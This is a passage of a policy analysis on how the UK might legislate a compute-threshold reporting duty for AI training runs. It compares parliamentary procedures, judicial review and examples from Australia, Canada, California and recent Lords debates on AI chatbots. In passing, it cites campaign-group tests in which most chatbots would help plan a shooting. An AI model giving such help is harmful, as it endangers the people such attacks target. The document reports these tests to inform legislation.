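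The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee reports on whether regulations raise important policy issues or might fail to achieve their aim, and whether the department has explained itself and consulted properly. If regulations lowered the threshold for reporting or registration and officials had not estimated how many more developers this would catch, this committee would be the most likely to complain. It cannot stop or amend regulations, and the Commons has no equivalent committee.

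### Lowering a threshold under each procedure

This example uses the duty, described in the previous section, to give 30 days' notice of a training run above the prescribed size. Existing regulations set the size at 10²⁶ FLOP, and a minister wants to lower it to 10²⁵. The new regulations, or a draft of them, are ready on Monday 7 June 2027. Assume that both Houses sit until Wednesday 21 July and return on Wednesday 1 September.

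Under the negative procedure, the minister signs the regulations on 7 June and lays them the same day. The *Statutory Instruments Act 1946* normally requires ministers to lay such regulations before they come into force, but it sets no minimum gap between the two, so the duty could bind developers from 7 June. The duty could take effect before laying if that were essential and the minister told the Speakers of both Houses why. By convention, ministers allow at least 21 days after laying, which would move the date to 28 June. A minister who ignored the convention could expect criticism from the joint committee, though the regulations would still be law.

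Either House then has 40 days, counting the day of laying, to vote for annulment. The count leaves out any period when both Houses are away for more than four days (Erskine May, *Time limits*). Here the period ends on Friday 16 July. MPs who object must table a motion known as a prayer, a type of early day motion with no guaranteed debating time. According to the Institute for Government, only prayers from the official opposition, or with a lot of support, are likely to reach a debate and a vote. In the Lords, a single member can secure a debate. If the Commons debate comes after 16 July, MPs can still criticise the regulations but cannot annul them.

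If the Lords voted for annulment on, say, 7 July, the new threshold would stop applying from that date and the King in Council would revoke the regulations. Notices that developers had already sent would remain valid. It is less clear whether officials could still punish a developer who had broken the rule in June, because the 1946 Act bars "further proceedings" under the regulations but preserves what people have already done under them. The revocation might not restore the old threshold. Under the Interpretation Act 1978, revoking a rule does not normally revive the one it replaced, so a careful drafter would provide for the 10²⁶ figure to return. The 1946 Act also expressly leaves the minister free to make the same regulations again the next day, though few ministers would want to defend doing so.

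Under the **made affirmative procedure**, the duty can bind as soon as the minister signs the regulations on 7 June, before Parliament has seen the text. Both Houses must then approve the regulations within a period set by the parent Act, usually 28 or 40 days. UK Parliament's *Scrutiny end date* counts this period from the day the minister signs. A 28-day period would end on Sunday 4 July, and the regulations would lapse unless both Houses had approved them by then. Under some Acts, they end on the day either House votes against them. Parliament usually keeps this procedure for urgent cases.

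The duty to give 30 days' notice limits the gain in speed. If the threshold drops on 7 June, a developer planning to start a run on 14 June can't comply without postponing it. The earliest run for which a developer could give full notice would start on 7 July, three days after the regulations would lapse without Parliament's approval. For the procedure to be useful, the regulations would need a transitional rule requiring immediate notice of runs due to start within the month. Developers would also have a defence to prosecution if the regulations were unpublished at the time of the alleged offence, unless officials had taken reasonable steps to publicise them.

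Under the draft affirmative procedure, the minister lays a draft on 7 June. It has no legal effect until both Houses approve it and the minister signs it. In the Commons, a temporary committee of about seventeen MPs normally debates the draft for up to 90 minutes. The committee can't block it, and the whole House then votes, usually without further debate. In the Lords, peers often debate it in Grand Committee, where any member can speak but nobody can vote, and the House decides afterwards. The Hansard Society's *Delegated legislation* (2022) defines the terms for these stages.

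No Act sets a minimum time for Parliament to approve draft regulations, so the shortest lawful timetable depends on how fast the two Houses will act. The Hansard Society's *Changing EU ‘exit day’* described how, in March 2019, the government needed to change the date of Brexit in British law within days. Ministers laid the draft on a Monday, both Houses approved it on the Wednesday and a minister signed it on the Thursday. On that timetable the lower AI threshold would take effect on Thursday 10 June. Without an emergency, the Lords would wait for both scrutiny committees. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee considers each week's instruments on a Tuesday about ten days later, which here would be 22 June. If both Houses voted on Thursday 24 June, the minister could sign that evening and the duty could take effect on Friday 25 June, though most drafts take longer.

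If either House refuses, the threshold stays at 10²⁶. The Commons can use the Parliament Acts to override the Lords on most bills, but not on regulations, so a refusal by the Lords is final unless the minister lays a new draft. Peers have seldom refused regulations, and more often pass a motion of regret, which records their disapproval without blocking the regulations.

Peers may get less time to debate regulations. In April 2026 the Lords Procedure and Privileges Committee proposed a trial that would limit debates on regulations in the chamber to 60 minutes, with extensions in exceptional cases, and add a weekly Grand Committee session for them. According to Hansard's *Procedure and Privileges Committee* (2026), the Green peer Baroness Bennett worried that the limit would shut down debate on important issues, and recalled that peers had spent three or four hours on the proscription of Palestine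 Action. The committee's chair replied that the aim was more certainty about timing, and promised a review in spring 2027. An hour is probably enough to debate one compute threshold, but it would be tight for regulations that also set the contents of the notice, the counting rules and the penalties.

The **super-affirmative procedure** varies between Acts, but a typical version is in the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006, which lets ministers amend Acts to reduce burdens on business. The minister first consults, which could take months, and then lays a draft order with an explanation. For 60 days, either House can pass a resolution on the draft and committees can make recommendations. The minister must take account of these resolutions and recommendations, report to Parliament on the comments received, and then proceed with the original draft or lay a revised one. Both Houses must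 still approve the order. A committee can also block it by recommending that the minister drop it, unless the House concerned overrules the committee.

This procedure gives Parliament the best chance of the four of getting 3 × 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁵, because members can ask for a different figure while the minister can still change it. It is also by far the slowest. If the 60 days were counted from 7 June, 45 would pass before the summer recess and the remaining 15 would end on 15 September. With votes the next day, the duty could apply from Friday 17 September. By then, the 50,000-chip cluster from the previous section, which needs 23 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, could finish four runs just under the old threshold, and their developer would not have to report any of them.

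| Procedure | Earliest the 10²⁵ duty could bind | If a House objects |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 7 June (28 June by convention) | The duty ends on the day of the vote, if that is by 16 July |
| Made affirmative | 7 June | The duty lapses by 4 July, under a 28-day limit |
| Draft affirmative | 10 June at the 2019 pace, 25 June with normal committee scrutiny | The duty never takes effect |
| Super-affirmative | 17 September, after consultation | The minister can revise the draft, but it fails if either House finally rejects it |

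The table suggests that the draft affirmative procedure is better suited to AI than its reputation implies. It can take only days longer than the faster procedures if the government finds the time, and the 30-day notice period would offset most of their advantage. The serious delay comes during a long recess, when Parliament is not sitting to approve a draft. An Act could address this by using the draft affirmative procedure in general and allowing the made affirmative procedure only where the minister certifies that the matter is urgent.

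The Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which covers surveillance, requires certain regulations to wait 40 days before a vote, or 60 if either House or its scrutiny committee asks for more time within the first 30. If this procedure applied to the AI threshold, the 40 days would end on 16 July, and the duty could take effect from Monday 20 July if both Houses voted that day. Some other Acts use the affirmative procedure for the first regulations under a power and the negative procedure for every later set. That would suit a duty whose first regulations are the most controversial, but later changes to a compute threshold may matter more, since the first regulations might cover five companies and the next set fifty.

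### What the courts add

A court can quash regulations that go beyond the minister's power even after both Houses have approved them, because approval by resolution doesn't change the limits in the Act. In 2017, for example, the Supreme Court quashed an order that imposed fees on workers bringing employment tribunal claims, although both Houses had approved it. The judges found that the fees stopped people from getting justice, and that Parliament had not authorised ministers to do that.

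The leading case on Henry VIII powers is *R (Public Law Project) v Lord Chancellor*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2016. A 2012 Act listed the kinds of legal case eligible for public funding and let the Lord Chancellor change the list by order. The Lord Chancellor drafted an order that would have denied funding to most people who did not meet a residence test. All seven judges held that the power did not allow this, because Parliament had let the minister add or remove kinds of legal service, and the order excluded a group of people whatever service they needed. Lord Neuberger, who gave the judgment, said that courts should read a power to amend an Act narrowly when its scope is in doubt, because Parliament is unlikely to have meant to give ministers more freedom to change its Acts than it clearly stated.

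An AI company could cite that judgment when challenging regulations. Suppose the Act set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and let the Secretary of State "amend the amount". Lowering it to 10²⁵ would almost certainly be lawful. A minister who replaced the compute test with one based on the developer's revenue, or required reports only from foreign-owned companies, would probably lose in court. Either change might be good policy, but Parliament would have authorised the minister to change only the number.

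A court can reject even a change of number if it conflicts with the wording of the Act. In 2023 the Home Secretary used a Henry VIII power to define the "serious disruption" that lets police restrict protests as anything "more than minor". Both Houses approved the regulations, but after a challenge by the campaign group Liberty, the High Court ruled in 2024 that "serious" could not mean "more than minor". The Court of Appeal agreed in 2025. An AI Act might similarly allow regulations only for "the most powerful models", a phrase close to the one in Labour's manifesto. As training gets cheaper, dozens of ordinary models could pass 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer could argue that a threshold set there no longer identified the most powerful. Drafters could avoid that argument by putting the range of permitted figures in the Act and omitting descriptions such as "most powerful".

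Litigation is a limited safeguard. A claimant must act promptly, and normally within three months. The court will consider whether the minister had the power and used it fairly and rationally, not whether 10²⁵ is the best threshold, and judges defer considerably to ministers on technical questions. Since 2022 judges have also been able to suspend a quashing order, which gives the minister time to replace the regulations, or to limit the order's effect to the future. A developer who wins might therefore still have to report for some months.

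### Australia and Canada

In Australia, federal regulations normally take effect as soon as the day after officials register them, much as under the British negative procedure. The government must table them in both Houses within six sitting days, and any member then has 15 sitting days to propose disallowing them. If the House has not dealt with the motion within a further 15 sitting days, the law treats the regulations as disallowed. An Australian government therefore cannot save its regulations by never finding time for the motion, as a British government can when it faces a prayer in the Commons.

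A House can also disallow a single provision. If the AI regulations contained a new threshold and a new reporting form, the Australian Senate could strike out the threshold and keep the form. The earlier threshold would automatically apply again, and for six months the government could not remake the provision without the Senate's agreement. Regulations still bind from the start, so the Australian system causes little delay. Its weakness is that an Act can exempt regulations from disallowance.

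Canada's Parliament mostly reviews regulations after they take effect. Regulations under federal Acts usually need no parliamentary vote. A joint committee of MPs and senators examines them, mainly for legality and drafting, and writes to the department when it finds a problem. If the department doesn't fix the problem, the committee can propose revoking the regulation. Each House is treated as having adopted the committee's resolution after 15 sitting days unless a minister forces a debate, and if both Houses adopt it, the government must revoke the regulation within 30 days. The committee could catch AI regulations that exceeded their Act or contradicted themselves. It would do little for a member who thought the reporting threshold was too low, since it does not judge policy, and by the time it reported, developers might have been filing notices for a year or more.

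## The case for fixing the duty in an Act

Some people argue that the bill should contain the whole reporting duty, because MPs and peers can amend a bill but not regulations. Such a bill might require anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to notify the Secretary of State 30 days before starting. It would list what the notice must contain and set the fine for failing to notify. The minister would design the form, and changing the 10²⁶ figure would take another Act.

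Two House of Lords committees made the general case for setting policy in Acts rather than regulations in reports published on 24 November 2021, after Brexit and the pandemic had led ministers to make many regulations. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, in *Democracy Denied?*, argued that bills should contain the "principal aspects of policy" and leave only detailed implementation to ministers. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, in *Government by Diktat*, added examples of how ministers had used their powers. Neither report is about AI, and both committees accept that no government can manage without regulations. But a compute threshold decides who has to comply with a reporting duty, so it is hard to call it a detail of implementation.

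### What Parliament gains by deciding

Suppose a bill set the reporting threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a university told its MP that this would catch a publicly funded model for medical research. The MP could propose an exemption, and the minister would have to explain in committee why universities should report. If the MP lost, a peer could try again in the Lords, where governments usually lack a majority. If the threshold were in regulations, the MP would get at most one debate and could not propose the exemption. A government with a large Commons majority can still reject every amendment, so the main gain is that ministers have to defend each choice in public and sometimes give way.

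Parliament has a stronger claim to decide whether failing to report is a crime. The DPRRC expects the Act to contain the maximum penalty, and asks for a "compelling justification" for letting regulations set the ingredients of an offence. The Lords Constitution Committee also objected to ministers creating offences through broad powers, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Peers criticise growing use of 'Henry VIII' powers by successive governments*. If a minister lowered an AI threshold in June, a start-up could commit a crime in July by beginning a training run that was lawful in May. Parliament accepts this for minor offences. Regulations set out who has to wear a seat belt, for example, and few people object, probably because the maximum fine is £500. The objection is much stronger if an executive could go to prison.

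Companies also want to know the rules before they spend money. A developer may order chips and electricity years before using them, and a minister could change a threshold in regulations within weeks. This argument seems the weakest if the duty is only to send a notice, because a notice costs very little compared with the training run. It matters more if passing the threshold also triggers safety tests or security requirements. But a fixed threshold is also easier to avoid, because a developer can stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and know that the threshold won't change for years.

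The last argument is that a power remains after the minister who asked for it has gone. The DPRRC therefore judges a power by what "any future government" could do with it, whatever the present one intends. A minister might want a power to require "prescribed information" only to learn the size and date of training runs, but a successor could use it to demand the models themselves. A successor could also use a power over the threshold to end the duty in practice. If the threshold were raised to 10³⁰ FLOP, the 50,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples would need more than 600 years to reach it. People who want strict reporting therefore have as much reason as developers to distrust a broad power, as the fate of the American proposal of 2024 suggests.

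### Skeleton bills and the government's reply

Critics of skeleton bills object that Parliament cannot judge a law whose content does not exist yet. In the *Queen's Speech Debate* (2022), reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Lord Judge, a former Lord Chief Justice, found it extraordinary that Parliament passed such bills, because it was giving ministers powers before they knew how they would use them. By the 1998–99 session, the House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee had called only four bills skeletal since its creation. *Democracy Denied?* lists many more, including a bill on haulage permits in which 16 of the 24 clauses contained delegated powers.

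Skeleton bills arise partly because departments bring bills to Parliament before they have finished their policy. Dame Elizabeth Gardiner, then the government's chief drafter of bills, admitted to the committees that this happened, and said that there could be practical or political reasons to go ahead anyway. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee replied that such a bill is always premature. Introducing a bill early may not even save time. Gardiner said that the Childcare Bill, the 2015 skeleton described earlier, "ground to a halt for months" while the policy caught up. She defended a bill of the same year on devolving powers to English cities, where a framework was probably the only possible solution. An AI reporting duty looks more like the childcare case, because ministers can already know whether they want reports before or after training, and from whom, even though they can't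 know what threshold will suit 2030.

The committees found little evidence that Parliament makes up for the gaps in skeleton bills when the regulations arrive. Between 1968 and 2021 the Lords defeated the government over only five instruments. Ministers responded to the last of these defeats, over cuts to tax credits in 2015, by commissioning a review the next day. It recommended letting the Commons override the Lords on regulations. The government left the law alone but warned that it would act if peers defeated it over regulations again.

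Parliament has also had to vote without basic information. In June 2021 ministers laid regulations requiring care home staff to have a Covid vaccination, with no assessment of how many might resign. They published one in November, after the policy was settled. Lord Hodgson, who chaired the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, recalled this in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 12th January 2023* (2023). The equivalent for AI would be a vote on a lower threshold without an estimate of how many developers it would cover.

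Writing the threshold into the Act would still leave ways to bypass Parliament. The DPRRC also criticised "disguised" legislation, meaning guidance, directions and similar documents that people have to follow in practice although Parliament may never have approved them. An Act could fix the figure at 10²⁶ FLOP and leave officials to explain in guidance which computations count. If they decided to count the compute that another model used to generate training data, they could bring in new developers without laying regulations. If Parliament is to control the threshold, the Act should therefore include the main counting rules as well.

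The committees recommended that a department introducing a skeleton bill declare it as one and justify it. They said the DPRRC should be able to hold up a bill with exceptionally wide powers while it questions the minister, and that regulations made under a skeleton clause should go through a tougher procedure, such as the super-affirmative. They also wanted the Cabinet Office to rewrite its *Guide to Making Legislation*, the manual for officials who prepare bills.

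Ministers replied in writing early in 2022. Lord True, the Leader of the House of Lords, defended their position in a debate in January 2023 (Parallel Parliament, *Democracy Denied (DPRRC Report) Debate*, 2023). He agreed that "vague, sweeping powers are inappropriate" and promised better training for officials, but he refused the skeleton declaration, partly because a skeleton bill would be hard to define precisely. That is true, but the proposal did not need a precise definition, because departments would have made the first judgement themselves and the committee would have questioned them if it disagreed.

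The changes since then have mostly been to guidance and paperwork. The Cabinet Office revised its guide and included some of the committee's wording, but Lord Blencathra, who had chaired the DPRRC, complained that officials were free to ignore it. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee published a follow-up report within months, and UK Parliament's *What next?* (2022) says that it gave further examples of ministers side-lining scrutiny. In 2023, after more criticism, the government agreed to set up a temporary steering group to improve how departments handle regulations, according to Local Government Lawyer. After the 2024 election Lord Hermer, the new Attorney General, said in a lecture that excessive reliance on skeleton legislation upset the balance between Parliament and ministers. Weeks later the DPRRC complained about the Football Governance Bill. The government's clause on AI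 agents, tabled in October 2026, also relies on regulations that ministers have yet to write.

### Canada's lapsed bill

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced a skeleton bill for AI, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the country's privacy law. Most of the duties applied to people responsible for a "high-impact system", which the bill defined as a system that met criteria in future regulations. A company might therefore be unable to tell from the bill whether it was covered. Regulations would also have set out how to assess and reduce risks, what notice a company had to give the minister when a system was likely to cause material harm, and when a system's unequal treatment of people was justified. The bill itself set the maximum fine for breaking these duties at C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

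Critics, including University of Ottawa law professor Teresa Scassa, objected to how much the bill left to regulations. They also complained that the government had not consulted the public before introducing it, and that the minister who promoted the AI industry would also enforce the rules. The government said it would consult on the regulations, which it expected to take about two years after the bill passed.

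In October 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, told MPs that he would amend the bill to name seven classes of high-impact system, including those used in hiring, health care and policing. The government had produced these details in sixteen months, while the bill was still before Parliament, which counts against the view that they have to wait for regulations. A Commons committee was still considering the bill on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced the end of the parliamentary session and all unfinished government bills lapsed.

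The lack of detail in Canada's bill was only part of the reason it stalled. The privacy half was contentious too, and a detailed AI law might have met even more opposition from companies that could see it applied to them. Still, leaving out the details did not produce a law quickly, and after two and a half years Canada had neither an Act nor regulations.

### California's threshold

California put its threshold in the statute. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and later fine-tuning or other material changes. Developers of these models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Those with annual revenue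 above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These larger developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not require developers to announce training runs or register models, but its drafters faced the same problem that a fixed threshold might go out of date.

In California, officials recommend changes and legislators make them. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions and report to the legislature on whether to update them. Among other things, it must consider whether developers could tell before training a model that the law would apply to them. The department cannot change the compute threshold on its own. This was a change of approach, and probably a deliberate one, because SB 1047,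 an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, would have let a state agency reset its threshold by regulation. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 for other reasons.

The Californian method takes time. Suppose the department recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ on 1 January 2027. A legislator could introduce a bill by February and the legislature could pass it by September, but an ordinary statute would not take effect until 1 January 2028. In that year, the 50,000-chip cluster could finish fifteen training runs just under 10²⁶ FLOP. The legislature can make a law take effect at once if two-thirds of each house agree, but it can also ignore the recommendation. The revenue test helps only if the threshold is too low, by sparing small companies the heaviest duties as computing gets cheaper and more of them may pass 10²⁶.

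### When the technology moves

The same delay is the main objection to fixing the duty in a British Act, and some of the strongest critics of delegation partly accept that objection. In the 2023 debate Lord Hodgson said that technology changes faster than Acts can, and that it was "entirely reasonable" for regulations to fill the gap. A department that wants a new Act also has to compete with other departments for time in Parliament. A one-clause bill changing 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would be a low priority unless something had already gone wrong.

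Lord Blencathra answered that both Houses can pass emergency legislation in a couple of days. They can, but a threshold that is slowly going out of date is not an emergency. An Act passed that quickly also skips most of the line-by-line examination that was the reason for using an Act.

A better reply is that the original Act can say when Parliament must look at it again. A review clause modelled on California's might require AISI to recommend a figure every year and the minister to publish a response. The clause would be weaker in Britain than in California, where a legislator can introduce a bill to carry out the recommendation and hope to pass it. British ministers control most of the Commons timetable, so a minister who disliked the recommendation could publish a response and do nothing more.

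An expiry date puts more pressure on ministers. The Armed Forces Act 2006, the legal basis for military discipline, lapses unless Parliament keeps renewing it, and governments have to bring in a new Act about every five years. MPs and peers can amend each of these bills, which ministers might not otherwise have introduced. If an AI reporting duty expired after three years, Parliament would have the same chance to amend it, with three years of reports to judge it by.

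The duty could lapse if nobody renews it in time. No government would let military discipline lapse, but an AI reporting duty has less political support, and an opponent could end it by delaying the renewal bill. In the United States, a 2015 law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber threats expired on 30 September 2025 because Congress had not extended it. Congress revived it in November, after a gap of about six weeks. In a gap that long, the 50,000-chip cluster could start and finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP without its owner having to report it. A drafter could reduce the risk by keeping the old duty in force for a year after the expiry date if a renewal bill is already before Parliament.

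A three-year term works for most of the duty, since the contents of a notice, the penalties and the secrecy rules should not need changing more often. It may be too long for the threshold. Parliament could set a different threshold in the Act for each year, but it would be guessing, and a wrong guess would stand until the Act expired.

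## The case for broad ministerial powers

Supporters of broad ministerial powers argue that Parliament should not set a compute threshold in the Act, because nobody drafting a bill in 2026 knows which threshold will suit 2029. The Act would require developers to report, and ministers would decide by regulations which developers this covers, at what size of training run, and what information they must provide. Ministers would amend the regulations as the technology changed. The broadest version of these powers would also let them replace compute with some other measure.

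No British Act lets ministers require AI developers to report or register models, but ministers asked Parliament in 2026 for other powers over AI in two bills. Most of their reasons would apply equally to a reporting duty.

### Moving categories and slow bills

When Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, asked the Lords for a power over AI chatbots, he said the wording had to be broad because there was "no stable technological line that separates one category of chatbot from another". A bank's customer-service assistant, a companion app and a tool that writes software can all run on the same model, and a company can turn one into another largely by changing its instructions. If an Act listed the kinds of chatbot it covered, companies would soon be selling something that was not on the list. A list of the kinds of model that developers must register would have the same problem.

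When ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, it had no clause on AI agents. By October 2026 they thought it needed one, and they could add it without a new bill only because Parliament had not yet passed the original.

The government's best evidence that Acts are slow is the history of that same bill. According to its *Summary of the Bill*, an official review in 2022 found that the 2018 cyber rules needed updating to keep pace with new threats and technologies. The bill was still not law at the start of December 2026. In the meantime, according to the department's original memorandum on the UK Parliament website, a ransomware attack in 2024 on an NHS supplier led hospitals to postpone more than 11,000 appointments and procedures. The same year, criminals attacked a company that ran payroll for the Ministry of Defence, exposing the records of 27,000 serving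 personnel, reservists and veterans. That company was a managed service provider, a firm that runs IT for other organisations. The 2018 rules did not generally cover such firms, and ministers had no power to add them.

The history shows the drawback of having no delegated power, but it is weaker evidence for a broad one, since a power to add new kinds of company would have been enough to cover the payroll firm. Most of the delay also came before Parliament was involved. The government took about three years to get from the review to a bill, and Parliament had spent about one year on the bill by December 2026. A minister with a delegated power would still have had to settle the policy, and a department that is slow to write a bill may be slow to write regulations too.

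Ministers also argue that threats develop faster than Parliament can pass bills. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's figures on the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete on its own. That length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. The bill was introduced about twelve and a half months before the start of December, enough time for the tasks to become about three times as long at the slower rate and nearly six times as long at the faster one. The National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. On 27 November the Department for Work and Pensions announced disruption to its online services, which Andy Burnham later said appeared to come from an attack using AI tools.

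But the centre also found that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A legal duty to fix known weaknesses doesn't go out of date when attackers find them sooner, but it may need a shorter deadline, and deadlines are well suited to regulations. Similarly, the threshold for an AI reporting duty may need frequent changes, while the penalty for lying probably does not.

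### The Tony Blair Institute's joint paper

In September 2024, when the government seemed about to publish an AI bill, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, brought together people from industry, universities and civil society to advise on it. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) sets out their recommendation to keep "thresholds, requirements, model access, evaluation metrics and reporting formats" largely out of the Act and leave them to authorities with the necessary expertise and money.

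Supporters of broad powers relied less on the slowness of Parliament than on uncertainty about AI. Experts disagreed about which risks were most pressing, and nobody was sure what future systems would be able to do or how to test them. This is a more serious argument than the one about speed, because even in a faster Parliament, MPs would have had little evidence for choosing between thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

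The group also advised against copying the companies' voluntary promises into an Act. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to assess the risks of their most advanced systems, set their own limits for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay within them, and decide in advance what to do if a model exceeded them. The group thought these promises sensible but hard to turn into law. For example, a company that sets its own limit can comply by choosing a lenient one.

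Ministers who cite the paper in favour of a broad power should note that the group wanted the Act itself to define terms such as "frontier AI" (roughly, the most capable general-purpose models), "public safety" and "open source". The Act would also impose binding duties to manage and report risks, at first only on well-funded developers. Departments, regulators and expert bodies would then handle the technical questions between them. An Act on these lines would let a minister change a compute threshold but not the definition of "frontier AI". The group left open whether the relevant secretaries of state should hold interim powers until a new regulator existed.

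They also told the government not to rush. More than two years later there is still no bill, so a minister would find it hard to blame the delay on Parliament's demand for detail.

### The power to amend the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires internet companies to protect people from illegal content, but it was written mainly for search engines and for services on which users see each other's posts. A chatbot that talks privately to one person can fall outside both groups. Earlier in 2026 the Lords debated two ways of dealing with AI chatbots, both as amendments to the government's Crime and Policing Bill. De Wolfe reported the arguments and the votes in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote terrorism*.

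Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on online safety, wanted the rule in the Act. Her amendment made it an offence to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism or gives advice on it, or to supply one without assessing these risks or without reducing the risks found. She cited tests by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight out of ten chatbots would help someone plan a shooting. Peers backed her by 203 votes to 148.

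The government's amendment instead allowed the Secretary of State to amend the Online Safety Act to minimise or mitigate the risks of harm from illegal AI-generated content. This is a Henry VIII power, and Hanson said the government had deliberately drawn it broadly. Ministers would consult before bringing regulations to both Houses for approval.

Hanson objected that Kidron's version would criminalise people who had neither intended nor known about the harm, and that it would apply only to companies based in Britain. These are serious faults, but neither is a reason to leave the whole subject to regulations. Peers could have fixed the first by adding a requirement of knowledge, and could at least have tried to fix the second by covering anyone who supplies a chatbot to British users. Hanson's point about categories is stronger, but it supports a smaller power than he asked for. Parliament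 could have let ministers extend the Online Safety Act's existing duties to new kinds of AI service without letting them rewrite those duties.

Kidron complained that the government's amendment "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection". She also objected to "one person in one department" being able to undo what Parliament had settled over eight years of debate. The lack of a promise is easy to fix, since an Act can require the minister to make regulations within a year. A deadline would not narrow the power, and might make its breadth a bigger problem by hurrying the minister into using it.

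Peers also approved the government's amendment, which was much wider than Kidron's, by 83 votes to 64. Only 147 peers voted on it, compared with 351 on Kidron's.

The government seems to have got the bill through Parliament before the session ended that spring. This changed nothing immediately for chatbot companies, because ministers still had to consult, write regulations and win a vote in each House.

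Ministers would struggle to use this power to make developers report training runs. They could plausibly require the supplier of a chatbot to submit an assessment of the illegal content the chatbot might produce. But a training run may never lead to a public chatbot, and its connection with illegal content is remote. After the *Public Law Project* case, a court would probably read the power narrowly.

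### A compulsory scheme held in reserve

Ministers offered a more careful model in August 2026, in a part of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that is not specifically about AI. They tabled 64 amendments that would let a minister give orders to organisations that use a risky supplier. Of these, 58 were consequential changes to other clauses. A minister might, for example, tell a water company to stop using a foreign firm's remote-control software. The department explained the powers in a second memorandum, dated 24 August, on the UK Parliament website.

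Regulations could bring new organisations within reach of these orders if the economy or daily life depends on what they do, or if they supply something that such an activity needs. The regulations would normally go through the draft affirmative procedure, in which both Houses vote first. If the minister considered the matter urgent, the made affirmative procedure would apply, with the vote afterwards. The department's example is a national security emergency with fast-emerging intelligence, but the legal test it describes requires only that the minister consider it necessary "by reason of urgency" to act without a prior vote, which could also cover situations that are not emergencies. The minister would have to consult before making the regulations, but only people the minister thinks appropriate.

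The amendments also include a referral scheme, which is the closest parallel to an AI reporting duty. At first, organisations could choose whether to refer a risky purchase to the government. If the risks grew, ministers could make regulations requiring them to refer certain kinds of purchase and penalising those that did not. Both Houses would have to approve the regulations in draft, and there is no faster procedure for urgent cases. The department reasons that the voluntary scheme is enough given current intelligence, and that by the time referral had to be made mandatory, companies would already know how the scheme worked.

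An AI bill could copy this almost exactly. AISI's agreements with developers would be the voluntary scheme, and Parliament would give ministers a power to require reports of training runs above a certain size, for use if the companies stopped cooperating. After Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of pre-release testing, a minister with such a power could have told the company that regulations would follow if it did so again. The threat might make the regulations unnecessary. Nation.Cymru reported that Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, worried that legal compulsion could lose Britain access to foreign models. The power would partly address that worry because it would place very little burden on cooperative companies.

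This is probably the best version of the case for ministerial powers, because Parliament would not have to guess a threshold years before anyone needed it. Much would depend on when a minister could use the power. The August memorandum gives two versions of the test for making referrals compulsory. The minister must first consider it "necessary and appropriate" for national security, but two paragraphs later the test is "necessary or expedient". The second test is much looser, since a minister can find a measure expedient merely because it is useful. An AI Act should use "necessary", and it could also list the events that would justify compulsion, such as a developer refusing a request for testing.

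Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* records Lord Holmes's objection that the scheme could force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing them. He has a point, because that would be licensing. An AI version could avoid this by requiring developers only to send a report and stating in the Act that they need not wait for a reply.

The memorandum also shows how little a department may have decided when it asks for a power. The amendments name the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a Cabinet Office minister, alongside the Secretary of State because the government had not yet decided which department would give the orders. The science and technology department had introduced the bill and written the first memorandum, but the bill had already moved to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport when Burnham reorganised the departments.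 Malcolm Dowden, a data lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said this raised practical questions about continuity in the team responsible for the bill. Members who had accepted one department's assurances about how it would use its powers were now dealing with another, within a year and under the same governing party.

MPs and peers outside the government have also sought ministerial powers over AI. Alex Sobel, whose bill would ban superintelligence, proposed an amendment allowing the Secretary of State to shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have to install the means of shutting systems down and hold regular exercises, and operators could challenge an order in the High Court. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, eleven MPs supported the amendment, including Conservatives, but the government did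 not endorse it. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar emergency powers, which he called a "vital safety net", as quoted in ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. By 4 September, ministers were exploring powers of their own to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security, according to Howse (2026), *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*.

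These emergency powers strengthen the argument for a reporting duty, because ministers cannot order a company to stop a training run that they don't know about. But the powers give little reason to set the duty's details in regulations.

### The clause on AI agents

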